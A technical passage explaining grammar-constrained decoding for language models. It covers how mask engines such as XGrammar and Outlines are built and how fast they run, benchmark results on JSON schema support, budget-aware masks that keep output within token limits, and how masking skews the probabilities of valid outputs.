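The index can take a long time to build if the automaton has many states. A list of up to 1,000 items, for example, needs separate states for each possible count. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested Outlines and other engines on real JSON schemas, which specify the fields and types of value that an object may contain. Outlines typically took 3 to 8 seconds to prepare a schema. Some features, including limits on the number of items, could raise this to between 40 seconds and 10 minutes.

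### A stack for nested objects

If the value of x can be either an integer or another object of the same kind, as in `{"x":{"x":7}}`, objects can nest to any depth. No finite automaton can handle every depth, so the checker needs a stack. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) describes an engine in which each grammar rule has its own small automaton. When an inner object starts, the checker saves on the stack the place where it must resume in the outer object. It removes that entry when the inner object ends.

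The engine cannot store a mask for every possible stack, because there are infinitely many. But most tokens are valid or invalid regardless of the stack. After `7`, the mask always permits `}` and forbids `Sure`. Only the validity of `}}` depends on the stack, because it closes two objects and so must appear inside an outer object.

Before generation, XGrammar tests every token at every position in the grammar's rules. It can accept or reject a token in advance if the token's text stays within the current rule or enters a rule nested inside it. If the text runs past the end of the current rule, XGrammar must check the token against the stack during generation. With a JSON grammar and Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, only 1,134 tokens needed this later check.

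Many of those tokens are invalid whatever the stack contains. In the example, a token `}7` could never be valid, because no rule lets a digit follow a closed object. Dong and colleagues worked out in advance what can follow each rule, which reduced the number of tokens to check from 1,134 to 120. If a grammar allows several readings of the prefix, the engine keeps a stack for each reading and permits every token that fits at least one of them.

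Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, eliminate the remaining token-by-token checks. They prove that, for any token, a finite automaton can recognise exactly the stacks that permit it. For `}}`, that automaton only has to detect whether there is an outer object to close. Their method merges the automata for all tokens into one. During generation, the merged automaton reads the stack once, and the state where it stops points to a complete mask computed in advance. The method works only for deterministic grammars, which let a parser read text without following several interpretations at once. Most programming languages have such a grammar.

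Each request from an AI agent may offer the model a different set of tools, each with its own format. *XGrammar-2* includes a test with 100 requests, each of which drew 500 tools at random from a pool of 1,908. No request could reuse another's complete grammar, but 95.6% of the grammars' parts were reusable. XGrammar-2 therefore stores masks for parts of grammars and computes many of them only when generation first needs them. It also lets the model write freely until it names a tool, then applies that tool's grammar. XGrammar-2 prepared grammars in about 10 milliseconds, while the original XGrammar took more than 1,000. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) addresses the case where new grammar rules arrive after part of the output has been generated.

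### Tokens that cross grammar symbols

A conventional parser reads grammar symbols, such as a bracket, a name or a number, which a separate program called the lexer assembles from characters. But a model's token may contain several symbols or only part of one. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes this misalignment as the main source of complexity in mask engines. Willard and Louf give the example of the Python fragment `def f`. An ordinary lexer would treat `f` as a complete function name, but the next token may turn it into `foo`.

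A simple mask might permit only tokens that match a single grammar symbol. In the JSON example, it would forbid `{"` and `":`. The model could still write every valid object using smaller tokens, but it might rarely use those tokens there. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) gives an example in which a model describes a person in JSON. Without a mask, the model starts a new line and picks a token that combines white space with a quotation mark. The simple mask forbids that token, so the model picks a tab instead, then puts tabs around the colons and commas. The result is valid JSON that the model would have been unlikely to write without the mask. Such masks can also reduce accuracy.

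Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call a method minimally invasive if the constrained model can still generate every valid output that the unconstrained model can generate from the same prompt. A mask that exactly follows Alpay and Senturk's definition meets this standard. It accepts or rejects each token based only on the token's text, so it permits the token `":` wherever those two characters fit.

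Tokens can also end in the middle of a character, because some characters take up several bytes and a tokenizer may split them. Dong and colleagues run their automaton on bytes for this reason. Li and colleagues reused a lexer that assumes each character lies within one token, and this assumption caused some of the few errors in their tests.

### One text, several tokenizations

With the 13-token vocabulary, a model can write `{"x":42}` in four ways, because it can produce `{"` and `":` each as one token or two. Real vocabularies allow many more. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that even "Hello, world" has hundreds of tokenizations. The tokenizer always produces the same one, called the canonical tokenization. The training data contains no others, but softmax still gives them some probability.

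Vieira and colleagues excluded all noncanonical outputs and rescaled the probabilities of the rest. This improved Llama 3.1 8B's fit to held-out text by 1.4 bits per text, which implies that only about 38% (2^−1.4) of the model's complete outputs are canonical. The share is low because a single unusual split anywhere in an output makes it noncanonical, even though each such split is improbable.

They also built a mask that permits only canonical tokenizations. For byte-pair encoding, the most common kind of tokenizer, this mainly requires checking whether each new token can follow the previous one. A few pairs need special treatment because real tokenizers split text into chunks first. In GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, two separate newline tokens are canonical if more text follows but not at the end of a text.

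Ordinary format masks permit noncanonical tokenizations too, and this can change what the model writes. Zhang and Arora (2026), in *Grammar-as-a-Drafter*, asked models for character profiles in JSON with fixed field names and indentation. At the first indentation, Qwen3.5-0.8B gave a single space a logit of 16.88 and the canonical token, three spaces, 16.63, so the single space was about 1.3 times as likely. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, chose the single space and then wrote the fixed text in small pieces. Across their main tests, masked outputs used 31% to 38% more tokens than outputs in which the engine inserted the fixed text in canonical form.

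The models also chose different values in the two versions, which agreed on only 47% to 69% of the numbers and 50% to 74% of the free-text values. When Zhang and Arora rescored the texts for two of the models, the version with canonical fixed text was more probable for about half of the requests (31 of 64 for each model). Zhang and Arora did not measure which version was more accurate.

Inserting fixed text can also cause problems, because the text may end where the model would not normally end a token. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues measured this using perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. In an example with Mistral 7B, output built around a fixed template had a perplexity of about 25, compared with 4 for unconstrained output. The template's perplexity was this high even with token healing, which removes the last token before a boundary and lets the model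 choose a new one that fits the same characters. This helps at the boundaries but leaves most of the template's tokens fixed.

### What masks cost

A mask depends only on tokens already generated, so Dong and colleagues compute it on the CPU while the GPU computes the next logits. If the mask is ready first, it causes almost no delay. On their JSON task, an engine that tested the whole vocabulary took 66 milliseconds per token, while XGrammar with all its optimisations took 0.018 milliseconds. In a full serving system, Llama 3.1 8B took 6.3 milliseconds per token with a JSON schema mask and 6.2 without.

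Li and colleagues compared several engines using a single processor thread. With Llama 3's vocabulary, a mask took the following average times in microseconds (thousandths of a millisecond):

| Engine | JSON schemas | SQL | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser stack classification | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| LLGuidance | 73 | 826 | 1,352 |
| GreatGramma | 8,556 | 20,955 | 21,403 |
| XGrammar | 26,258 | 324,664 | 309,514 |

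For a single JSON request, the difference between 2 and 73 microseconds hardly matters when the model takes several milliseconds. But a server needs a separate mask for each request. At LLGuidance's speed, masks for 128 simultaneous Java requests would take 173 milliseconds of processor time per step. Li and colleagues found that their method had its largest overall speed advantage with small models and large batches.

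The XGrammar figures are hundreds of times higher than those of Dong and colleagues, who reported less than 40 microseconds per token for JSON schemas. Li and colleagues used a newer version with a different parser, and they converted the programming-language grammars by hand from another notation. The way a grammar is written can greatly affect speed. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars for the same set of texts always give the same masks, but one may require much more work than the other. One of their grammars builds strings of a's and b's one letter at a time, which takes constant work per letter. Another builds them by joining shorter strings, which gives a ten-letter string 4,862 possible parses. If an engine keeps a record of all parses, its work per letter grows at least as fast as the square of the length. This lower bound does not apply to every engine, because a mask requires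 only a yes or no for each token.

Parser stack classification is fast during generation because it does most of its computation beforehand. With Llama 3's vocabulary, this preparation took about 28 seconds and 3 GiB of memory per JSON schema, and 78 minutes and 255 GiB for SQL. With a new JSON schema, the method would save time over LLGuidance only after roughly 20 to 40 seconds of generating text. For a programming language, a model's developer could do the preparation once and share the result.

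Constraints can also speed up generation. Where the format allows only one continuation, such as a fixed field name, an engine can insert it instead of generating it token by token. *SGLang* (2023) introduced a version that adds this text in a separate step. In Geng and colleagues' tests on function-call schemas, the Guidance library, which used this kind of shortcut, took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the same model without constraints. Outlines and llama.cpp, another engine, took about 30.

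Zhang and Arora combined forced text with speculative decoding, in which a fast drafting method proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. The combination made generation about 2.7 times as fast as speculative decoding alone with one request at a time, but only 1.1 to 1.7 times as fast with 64 at a time. Part of the gain came from the shorter canonical tokenization.

### Which schemas the engines support

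JSONSchemaBench contains 9,558 schemas from sources such as public code repositories and function-calling data. Geng and colleagues count a schema toward an engine's declared coverage if the engine accepts it without an error, and toward its empirical coverage if the engine also produces a valid output in the test. True coverage would require the mask to permit every valid object and no others, which no finite number of outputs can establish.

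The open engines ran with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, and had 40 seconds to prepare each schema and another 40 to generate an output. OpenAI and Google's Gemini used their own models, so their figures are not directly comparable. Each cell gives the percentage of schemas accepted, then the percentage with a valid output.

| Engine | Function calls | Easy GitHub schemas | Hard GitHub schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
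| No mask | 100 / 90 | 100 / 65 | 100 / 13 |
| Guidance | 98 / 96 | 90 / 86 | 60 / 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 / 95 | 85 / 75 | 61 / 39 |
| XGrammar | 100 / 93 | 91 / 79 | 69 / 28 |
| Outlines | 99 / 95 | 86 / 59 | 47 / 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 | 30 / 29 | 9 / 9 |
| Gemini | 86 / 86 | 8 / 7 | under 1 |

The commercial services rejected most GitHub schemas but nearly always produced valid output for those they accepted. The open engines accepted many more but failed more often. Outlines did badly on hard schemas mainly because it timed out.

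A valid output does not show that the mask was correct, because the model may have followed the schema even without the mask. Geng and colleagues also used the official JSON Schema test suite, which lists valid and invalid objects for 45 categories of features. XGrammar failed to prepare a schema in only 3 categories but permitted at least one invalid object in 38. Guidance failed to prepare a schema in 25 categories but permitted an invalid object in only one. Software that uses an overly permissive mask still has to check the finished output.

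These results date from January 2025, and the engines have changed since. Li and colleagues used MaskBench for their 2026 comparison, which extends JSONSchemaBench with valid and invalid objects for each schema. XGrammar, LLGuidance and parser stack classification all handled at least 99.6% of these objects correctly. However, the test included only schemas that a script could translate into a working grammar. The scores show that engines can apply such a grammar reliably, but they do not measure how many real schemas an engine can translate.

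*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) also checks whether the values in the output are correct, since an object can match its schema and still contain the wrong number.

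## Why permitted tokens can still end in an invalid output

The output can be invalid even if the mask applies its grammar correctly at every step. A mask normally permits a token if some continuation would make the text valid, but that continuation may need more tokens than the budget has left. Some masks use a weaker check and only test whether the text has already broken a rule.

### Three tests of a prefix

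A checker can test whether a prefix has already broken a rule, whether it can be completed at some length, and whether it can be completed within the token budget. Suppose a list of digits must sum to 20. The prefix 9, 9, 3 has already broken the rule, because its total is 21 and no further digit can lower it. If no digit may appear twice, 9, 7, 2, 1 has broken no rule, since its digits all differ and sum to 19. But reaching 20 requires another 1, so the prefix cannot be completed at any length. If digits may repeat, 0, 0 can be completed as 0, 0, 9, 9, 2, but not if the list must have exactly three digits.

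In the earlier example of three equally likely digits, a mask that only keeps the running total at or below 20 permits every first and second digit, because two digits add up to at most 18. Of the 100 equally likely pairs, 64 add up to 10 or less, and no third digit can bring those totals to 20. For each of the other 36 pairs, one digit brings the total to 20, but the mask also permits smaller digits. As a result, only 5.1% of outputs are valid, compared with 3.6% without a mask.

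If the mask also tests the finished sum, it permits only the correct last digit, and 36% of runs succeed. To avoid dead ends altogether, the mask must check at every step that the remaining digits can still bring the total to 20.

### Running out of tokens

The same problem arises in a data format, as with the nested objects from the last section, where the value of x can be another object. Suppose the budget is 12 tokens, including the end token. Opening an object takes at least three tokens (`{"`, `x` and `":`), so a model that has opened two objects has used at least six. Opening a third would bring the count to at least nine, and finishing would take at least four more (a number, `}}`, `}` and the end token), for a total of at least 13, which exceeds the budget.

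An ordinary mask still permits the third opening, because the text could be completed with a larger budget. Generation then stops in the middle of the object, even though the mask permitted every token. Dang and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, Outlines, XGrammar and the OpenAI API all have this weakness.

White space can also use up the token budget, because JSON allows any amount of it between symbols. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured outputs* warns about this in its section on JSON mode, an older feature that enforces JSON syntax but no particular schema. If the prompt does not ask for JSON, the model may write white space until it reaches the token limit.

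### Budget-aware masks

Dang and colleagues solve the problem for finite automata by working backward from the end of the budget. Let n be the budget and let βₜ(s) be 1 if an automaton in state s after t tokens can reach an accepting state in exactly n − t more tokens, and 0 otherwise. Outputs that finish early count too, because padding brings them to n tokens. The recursion is:

βₙ(s) = 1 if s is an accepting state

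βₜ₋₁(s) = 1 if some token leads from s to a state s′ with βₜ(s′) = 1

At step t, the mask permits a token only if it leads to a state where βₜ is 1. Every such state has at least one permitted next token, except at the last step, where the state must be accepting. If β is also 1 for the starting state, every output is therefore valid.

For the three digits, the states are running totals. After three digits, the only acceptable total is 20. After two digits, any total from 11 to 20 is acceptable, because the last digit can add at most 9. After one digit, any total from 2 to 20 is acceptable. The mask therefore forbids 0 and 1 as first digits, and after a first digit of 2 it permits only 9.

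The recursion does not use the model's probabilities, so a system can run it before generation starts. Dang and colleagues store the automaton as matrices of zeros and ones, which lets a GPU test the whole vocabulary at once.

One experiment compared ordinary and budget-aware masks on 1,000 function-calling requests, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a budget of 128 tokens. Each method generated either 4 or 16 weighted partial outputs in parallel. Ordinary masks satisfied the JSON constraint in 95.3% of cases with 4 partial outputs and 95.4% with 16, so the extra outputs hardly helped. For calls in a Python-like syntax, the figures were 98.1% and 99.2%. Budget-aware masks reached 100% in all four settings.

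The extra check added little time. Generation took 1.69 milliseconds per token without constraints, 1.83 with ordinary masks and 1.86 with budget-aware masks, which is 1.10 times the unconstrained time. However, the guarantee covers only the form of the output. When few tokens are left, the mask may make the model end a string or a list earlier than it otherwise would.

### Distances to a valid ending

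The backward recursion needs a finite set of states, which a grammar with unlimited nesting does not have. Collura and colleagues therefore cap the height of the stack and, for each configuration below the cap, estimate how many tokens it takes to finish the text. They find the fewest tokens that can produce each grammar symbol, then add up these counts along the route to a valid ending that has the smallest total. This total is the configuration's distance. If K tokens remain, the method discards any next token that leads to a distance above K − 1.

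Their example is a language of balanced parentheses followed by an x, with a budget of three tokens. After one opening parenthesis, a second would leave one token, but the two closing parentheses and the x would take three. The method therefore discards the second opening parenthesis, and the output becomes `()x`.

The distance may overestimate the number of tokens needed to finish the output, but it never underestimates it. A distance within the budget guarantees that a completion fits, because the computation has found one. A completion may still fit when the distance exceeds the budget. For example, a single `}}` token can close two objects, but counting each symbol separately gives two tokens. The method can therefore discard a token that would have led to a valid output within the budget.

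At each step, the candidates are the model's most probable tokens plus some that the automaton adds. The added tokens always include the first token of a known completion. Collura and colleagues prove that the method returns at least one valid output if the distance at the start is within the budget. The method uses beam search, which extends several promising partial outputs in parallel and returns the best finished one. It therefore searches for a probable valid output rather than sampling from the constrained target.

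They compared it with mask engines on 100 JSON requests with a budget of 120 tokens, then ran the other engines again with larger budgets. These are the percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Budget | Parses as JSON | Matches the schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 120 | 96 | 89 |
| Guidance | 512 | 98 | 90 |
| Outlines | 120 | 94 | 90 |
| Outlines | 512 | 99 | 91 |
| SynCode | 120 | 88 | 79 |
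| SynCode | 512 | 100 | 83 |
| Distance-guided decoding | 120 | 100 | 100 |

Budgets of up to 4,096 tokens brought almost no further improvement. Collura and colleagues conclude that ordinary masks fail because they give the model no signal to stop opening structures and start closing them. That can explain outputs that do not parse, but with 512 tokens, all of SynCode's outputs parsed and 17% still did not match the schema. These failures more likely occurred because the mask did not enforce the whole schema. Distance-guided decoding therefore probably scored perfectly because it used a separate grammar for each schema as well as accounting for the budget.

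The method took 3.96 seconds per JSON output, compared with 1.74 without constraints. Computing the distances took an average of 0.29 seconds per JSON schema, but 3 hours and 40 minutes for an SQL grammar that allowed up to three nested queries. Validity is also a poor indicator of quality. When the method kept only one partial output, every SQL query was still valid, but only 22% returned the right result, compared with 61% when it kept four. When all of the model's candidates fail the check, the method has to use one of the automaton's proposals, however low its probability under the model.

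*TruncProof* (2026) also keeps JSON within a token limit. It relies on properties of LL(1) parsers, which use only the next symbol to choose a grammar rule.

### Keeping a valid ending in reserve

In some formats, an output must do more than close its brackets before it can end. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, studied a model that turns sentences into graphs of their meaning. An entry such as "Patient +2" points to the concept two places later, so the output cannot end until the model has written at least two more concepts. A context-free grammar cannot check such references.

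Zhang's method, accepting-path decoding, does not need an exact distance. It always stores one complete ending that would make the current prefix valid within the budget. At each step:

1. The method looks at the tokens that the model ranks above the next token of the stored ending, starting with the most probable.
2. For each one, it tries to build a new ending from the requirements that are still open, and it runs the full checker on the result. It writes the first token for which this works and stores the new ending.
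3. If no token works, it writes the next token of the ending it already has.

In every case, the method still has a verified ending that fits, so a failed search can never make the output invalid. The only loss is that the method sometimes has to use a token to which the model assigned a lower probability.

Zhang tested 1,132 sentences with a small fine-tuned model and a limit of 68 tokens, enough for about 90% of the reference graphs. Accepting-path decoding produced valid graphs for all the sentences, compared with 93.5% for an ordinary mask. It also raised the average similarity to the reference graphs from 86.3 to 91.3 out of 100. Nearly all of this gain came from 74 graphs that were cut off under the ordinary mask and scored as zero.

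A simpler method that searched for a new ending at every step but stored none failed on only one sentence. Storing an ending matters more when the search is unreliable. The simpler method completed 799 sentences when Zhang randomly withheld 25% of new endings, and 344 when he withheld 75%. Accepting-path decoding completed all 1,132 in both cases.

Two alternatives that need less computation also worked in some cases. One lets the ordinary mask run, then removes tokens from the end until a valid ending fits. It scored almost the same but removed up to 23 tokens from an output, which is a problem if another program reads the text as it is generated. The other stops generation a fixed number of tokens early and appends an ending. For AMR, a graph format in which most of the missing tokens are closing brackets, eight reserved tokens were always enough. In Zhang's main format, an ending could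 take up to 40 tokens, so a short reserve would sometimes fail and a long one would cut off content unnecessarily.

### When a running total fits in an automaton

A finite automaton can enforce a condition on a total if it has to distinguish only a fixed number of cases. It needs two states to check that a total is even. For a fixed target, it needs about one state for each total up to the target, and enforcing two targets together multiplies their state counts. For example, to enforce a line of exactly 8 words and 12 syllables, it has to track 9 × 13 = 117 combinations of counts.

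Numbers with several digits need more states, because the automaton must store both the sum of the finished numbers and the number in progress, which may be a 4 that becomes 47. For a target of 1,000, there are about 500,000 combinations of the two. No finite automaton can check that an invoice's total equals the sum of its items if the amounts have no upper limit.

Some schema rules require just as much memory. A case study of the company .txt on the JSON Schema website gives the example of requiring all items in a list to be different. To enforce this rule, a checker must remember every earlier item. Other rules make one field's validity depend on the value of another.

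The type of automaton also affects its size. Dang and colleagues consider a function with optional fields x1 to xn and y1 to yn, where a call must include at least one matching pair, such as x3 and y3. A deterministic automaton, which is always in exactly one state, needs a different state for each set of x fields that may have appeared, and there are 2ⁿ such sets. A nondeterministic automaton can be in several states at once, so it can track each pair separately, and its size grows in proportion to n. For their SQL constraint, the nondeterministic automaton that reads tokens had 31,858 states, while the computer ran out of memory building the deterministic one. The backward recursion works for both types.

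### Pruning spaces of programs

For constraints on what a program means, Nagy and colleagues reason about the set of all programs that a prefix could become. Their framework, ChopChop, takes a grammar and a set of pruners, which are functions that remove programs that break a constraint. In the earlier example of a sum of odd integers with an even total, ChopChop handles the prefix 1+2 as follows:

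1. It lists the ways to read the text. The 2 may be a finished number or the start of a longer one, such as 21.
2. It builds a description of every program that can follow from each reading. There are infinitely many, but the description can be finite because it refers to itself: a sum is either a number or a smaller sum plus a number.
3. One pruner removes all programs that contain an even number. This eliminates the reading in which 2 is finished and leaves only second numbers that start with 2 and end in an odd digit. Another pruner keeps sums with an even total, in which both sides are even or both are odd.
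4. It checks whether any program is left. Since 1+21 is, it accepts the prefix.

Nagy and colleagues call such a checker sound if every prefix it accepts is completable, and complete if it accepts every completable prefix. They call the decoding method as a whole sound if every output satisfies the constraint, and complete if every valid output has a probability above zero.

The decoder can be sound even if the checker is not, because the decoder tests the finished program and tries another continuation if the test fails. If the checker is complete, masking excludes no valid output that the model could otherwise have produced. With top-k or top-p sampling, the decoder can return each such output with at least the probability it had without the mask.

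Nagy and colleagues built a checker that is both sound and complete for programs that must be equivalent to a reference program under a set of rewriting rules. No checker can be both for type safety in a subset of TypeScript, so the one they built for that task is complete but not sound.

### Too permissive or too strict

A checker that is too permissive wastes time. In the three-digit example, the mask that tests only the running total and the finished sum succeeds in 36% of runs. A program that restarts after each dead end therefore needs 2.8 attempts on average, compared with 28 without a mask. But something must test the finished output, or invalid outputs will get through.

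A checker that is too strict rules out some valid outputs. Suppose the budget-aware mask also required the first digit to be at least 5. Every output would be valid, but 6 of the 36 valid outputs could never appear, even with retries. Testing the finished outputs for validity would not reveal the problem. If the correct answer were 2, 9, 9, every output would be wrong.

Distance-guided decoding may be too strict because it guarantees that outputs finish on time. ChopChop's type checker is complete but not sound, so it may instead be too permissive.

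### Exceptions that providers state

Commercial services advertise output that follows a schema, but their documentation lists exceptions. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* and OpenAI's guide both state that output may be incomplete if it reaches the token limit. Anthropic recommends retrying with a higher limit. A budget-aware mask would remove this exception for any schema with a valid output that fits within the limit, although some values might end abruptly.

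Both companies also exempt safety refusals from the schema and mark them in the response so that software can detect them. OpenAI adds that its content filter can stop an output partway through.

Anthropic lists one more exception, which produces no error or warning. If a schema limits a value to a fixed list of strings, the output may contain one of them with different capitalization. A program that compares the text exactly would reject it.

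Other limits concern the schemas themselves:

| Schema feature | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | not supported | supported, except on fine-tuned models |
| Length of lists | only a minimum of 0 or 1 | supported, except on fine-tuned models |
| Schemas that refer to themselves | not supported | supported |
| Optional fields | up to 24 per request | all fields required, but a field may allow an empty value |
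| Fields not named in the schema | not supported | not supported |

Both services return an error if a request uses a schema feature they do not support. Anthropic's software libraries can avoid some of these errors by changing the schema before sending it. For example, they turn an integer with a minimum of 100 into a plain integer and mention the minimum in the field's description. The mask then permits integers below 100, so some of the libraries' functions check the response against the original schema afterward. Changing the schema can also make the mask too strict. If an object's field names are not known in advance, the Python and TypeScript libraries send it as an object with no fields, and the model can then return only an empty object.

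Anthropic also limits schema complexity and stops preparing a grammar after 180 seconds. According to Anthropic, each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space. Dang and colleagues found similar growth in deterministic automata.

Google's guide *Structured outputs* describes responses that follow a supplied schema. In *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user quotes the guide's warning that the service may reject very large or deeply nested schemas. The user complains that the guide gives no threshold, so developers must find the limits by trial and error.

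## How masking changes the probabilities of valid outputs

Even a mask with none of these faults changes the probabilities of the outputs. With a budget-aware mask, every output is valid, but some appear more often and others less often than under the constrained target.

### A perfect mask on three digits

In the example of three digits that must sum to 20, a budget-aware mask allows any first digit from 2 to 9. The model gives all digits the same probability, so each of these eight has probability 1/8 after rescaling. If the first digit is 2, the other two must both be 9, so the output 299 has probability 1/8. If the first digit is 9, the mask allows eight second digits, each of which leaves one possible last digit, so the output 992 has probability 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64.

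The model gives 299 and 992 a probability of 0.001 each, and the constrained target gives them 1/36 each. Under masked sampling, 299 is eight times as likely as 992 and 4.5 times as likely as it is under the target.

A first digit of 5 or less is the event whose probability differs most. It occurs in half of the masked outputs but in only 10 of the 36 valid outputs, so the total variation distance is 1/2 − 10/36 = 2/9.

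The bias comes from the rescaling. At each step, the sampler divides the permitted tokens' probabilities by their sum, and that sum depends on the prefix. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write out the result for a complete output y. If Zₜ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t on the way to y, masked sampling gives y the probability

q(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

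For 299, the sums are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and their product is 0.008. For 992, they are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, and their product is 0.064. Masking divides each valid output's probability by its own product, whereas the constrained target divides them all by P(V) = 0.036. An output therefore becomes too likely if the mask removes enough probability along its path to bring the product below P(V), as it does for 299.

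A mask that accounts for the token budget does not prevent this, because it still only allows or forbids each token. Dang and colleagues show the same effect with three binary digits, exactly one of which must be 1. If the model assigns equal probability to 0 and 1 at each position, masked sampling produces 100 with probability 1/2, and 010 and 001 with probability 1/4 each. Under the target distribution, all three have probability 1/3.

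### The correct rule for the next token

The missing quantity is future validity, the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from a given prefix, ends in a valid output. Write F(x) for the future validity of prefix x, and xv for the prefix after adding token v. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next token is v, given that the finished output is valid:

p*(v | x) = p(v | x) × F(xv) / F(x)

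Dividing by F(x) only rescales the products p(v | x) × F(xv) to sum to 1, because F(x) is their sum over all tokens v. The correct rule is therefore to multiply each token's probability by its future validity, F(xv), and rescale.

Following this rule at every step produces the constrained target exactly. When we multiply the steps, the future validity F in each numerator cancels with the F in the next denominator, leaving P(y) times F for the finished output, divided by F for the empty prefix. F is 1 for a finished valid output and P(V) for the empty prefix, so the result is P(y) / P(V). Lipkin and colleagues point out that this kind of conditioning is the only method that preserves the relative probabilities of all valid outputs.

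Alpay and Senturk identify the rule as a Doob h-transform, a general way to describe a random process given that some later event occurs. The transform multiplies the probability of each step by the ratio of a function h after the step to h before it, where h is future validity in this case.

In the digit example, a first digit of k leaves 100 equally likely pairs, of which k − 1 complete the sum. The digit's future validity is therefore (k − 1)/100, and the correct rule gives it probability 0.1 × (k − 1)/100 / 0.036 = (k − 1)/36. At the second step, every permitted digit has future validity 0.1, because exactly one of the ten possible last digits completes the sum. Masked sampling is therefore exact at that step, and only one digit is permitted at the last step, so all of the bias comes from the first digit.

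Masked sampling differs from the correct rule only in treating all permitted tokens as equally likely to lead to a valid output. Alpay and Senturk prove that it gives the right next-token distribution at a step exactly when those tokens are equally likely to do so.

Future validity depends on the model's probabilities as well as the number of valid completions. In an example by Alpay and Senturk, the only valid texts are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40% of the time. After "a", it stops with probability 0.1. After "b", it writes "a" with probability 0.01 and then stops. Each first letter leads to exactly one valid text, but the future validities are 0.1 and 0.01. Masked sampling produces "ba" 40% of the time, but its probability under the constrained target is only 0.004 / (0.06 + 0.004), or 6.25%.

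### The size of the bias at one step

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, with the average taken under the first distribution, and it is zero only if the two are identical. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, derive a formula for the divergence between the correct next-token distribution p* and the masked one, q:

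KL(p* ‖ q) = sum over permitted tokens v of p*(v | x) × log(F(xv) / F̄)

F̄ is the average future validity of the permitted tokens, weighted by their masked probabilities. The model's own probability for v cancels when we divide p* by q, so it does not appear inside the logarithm.

For the first of the three digits, F̄ is 0.045. The ratio F(xv) / F̄ ranges from 0.22 for a 2 to 1.78 for a 9, and the divergence at this step is about 0.14 nats. The divergence for a whole output is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over prefixes drawn from the target. The other two steps contribute nothing here, so the total is also about 0.14 nats.

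Alpay and Senturk give bounds that depend only on the ratio Γ between the highest and lowest future validity among the permitted tokens. The KL divergence in the opposite direction is at most log Γ, and the total variation distance at that step is at most √(½ log Γ). If no permitted token is more than 2% likelier than another to lead to a valid output, the total variation distance is at most 0.1.

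The bound is not very informative when future validity varies widely. In the digit example, Γ is 8 and the bound is 1.02, which rules nothing out because total variation distance cannot exceed 1. A single permitted token with a tiny future validity can also make Γ very large, even if the model almost never chooses that token.

### The diagnosis for grammars

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that grammar masks have this bias. The paper calls future validity "expected future grammaticality" and describes masking as a binary approximation to it, in which every value above zero becomes 1.

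In one experiment, researchers asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model, for a binary string ending in 1. Without a mask, it complied about 90% of the time. They then used a mask to enforce a grammar that permits only 17 strings: 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings that start with 1. With the mask, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1.

The model starts with 0 about as often as with 1, and after a 0 the mask leaves only 00000, so this string makes up about half of the outputs. If the other half start with 1, only about 60% of those end in 1, so there must be another cause, probably that the mask forces the model to stop after five digits even where it would have continued. Park and colleagues use illustrative probabilities of 0.3 for stopping after 11111 and 10⁻⁸ for stopping after 00000. The constrained target gives 00000 almost no probability because future validity includes this difference,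 which masking leaves out.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, apply the same grammar to a model that assigns equal probability to 0 and 1. Each of the 17 strings has probability 1/17 under the target distribution, but masked sampling produces 00000 with probability 1/2.

### What a mask repairs

A perfect mask fixes one of the two faults that Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe. It gives every invalid token probability zero, so none can rank above a valid token, and the masked distribution is order calibrated. But rescaling multiplies all the remaining probabilities by the same factor, so if one valid token is 50 times as likely as another before masking, it is still 50 times as likely afterward. Gu and colleagues measured a strong preference for two digits in Qwen3-8B. Because all ten digits were valid, a mask would not remove that preference.

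A mask makes high temperatures safer, because flattening the distribution can no longer let in invalid tokens. This removes the trade-off between validity and variety in the temperature theorem. However, even raising the temperature without limit only makes the permitted next tokens equally likely. The uniform digit model already makes them equally likely, and with a mask it still produces 299 eight times as often as 992, so it is not shape calibrated.

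### Uniform outputs or the model's preferences

The goal of shape calibration is a uniform distribution over the valid set, while the constrained target keeps the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs. Suppose a model must label a review as positive, neutral or negative, and assigns them probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The constrained target keeps these probabilities, while a uniform distribution gives each label a third and discards everything the model inferred from the review. But if the task is to generate random digits, a sampler that matched the constrained target would reproduce the model's bias toward certain digits.

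Sampling from the constrained target is the same as sampling uniformly from the valid outputs if the model is uniform and all outputs have the same length, because every output then has the same probability. The equivalence also holds at each step. For a uniform model, future validity is the fraction of possible completions that are valid. At a fixed length, every next token has the same number of possible completions, so weighting tokens by future validity gives the same probabilities as weighting them by their number of valid completions.

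When valid outputs vary in length, the model's distribution conditioned on validity differs from a uniform distribution over valid outputs, even if the model gives every token the same probability. Suppose that at each step the model gives probability 1/11 to each of the ten digits and to the end token, and that the valid outputs are 7 and 77. Including the end token, 7 takes two steps and 77 takes three, so conditioning on validity makes 7 eleven times as likely as 77, with probabilities of 11/12 and 1/12. A uniform distribution would give each 1/2.

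### Speculative decoding inherits the bias

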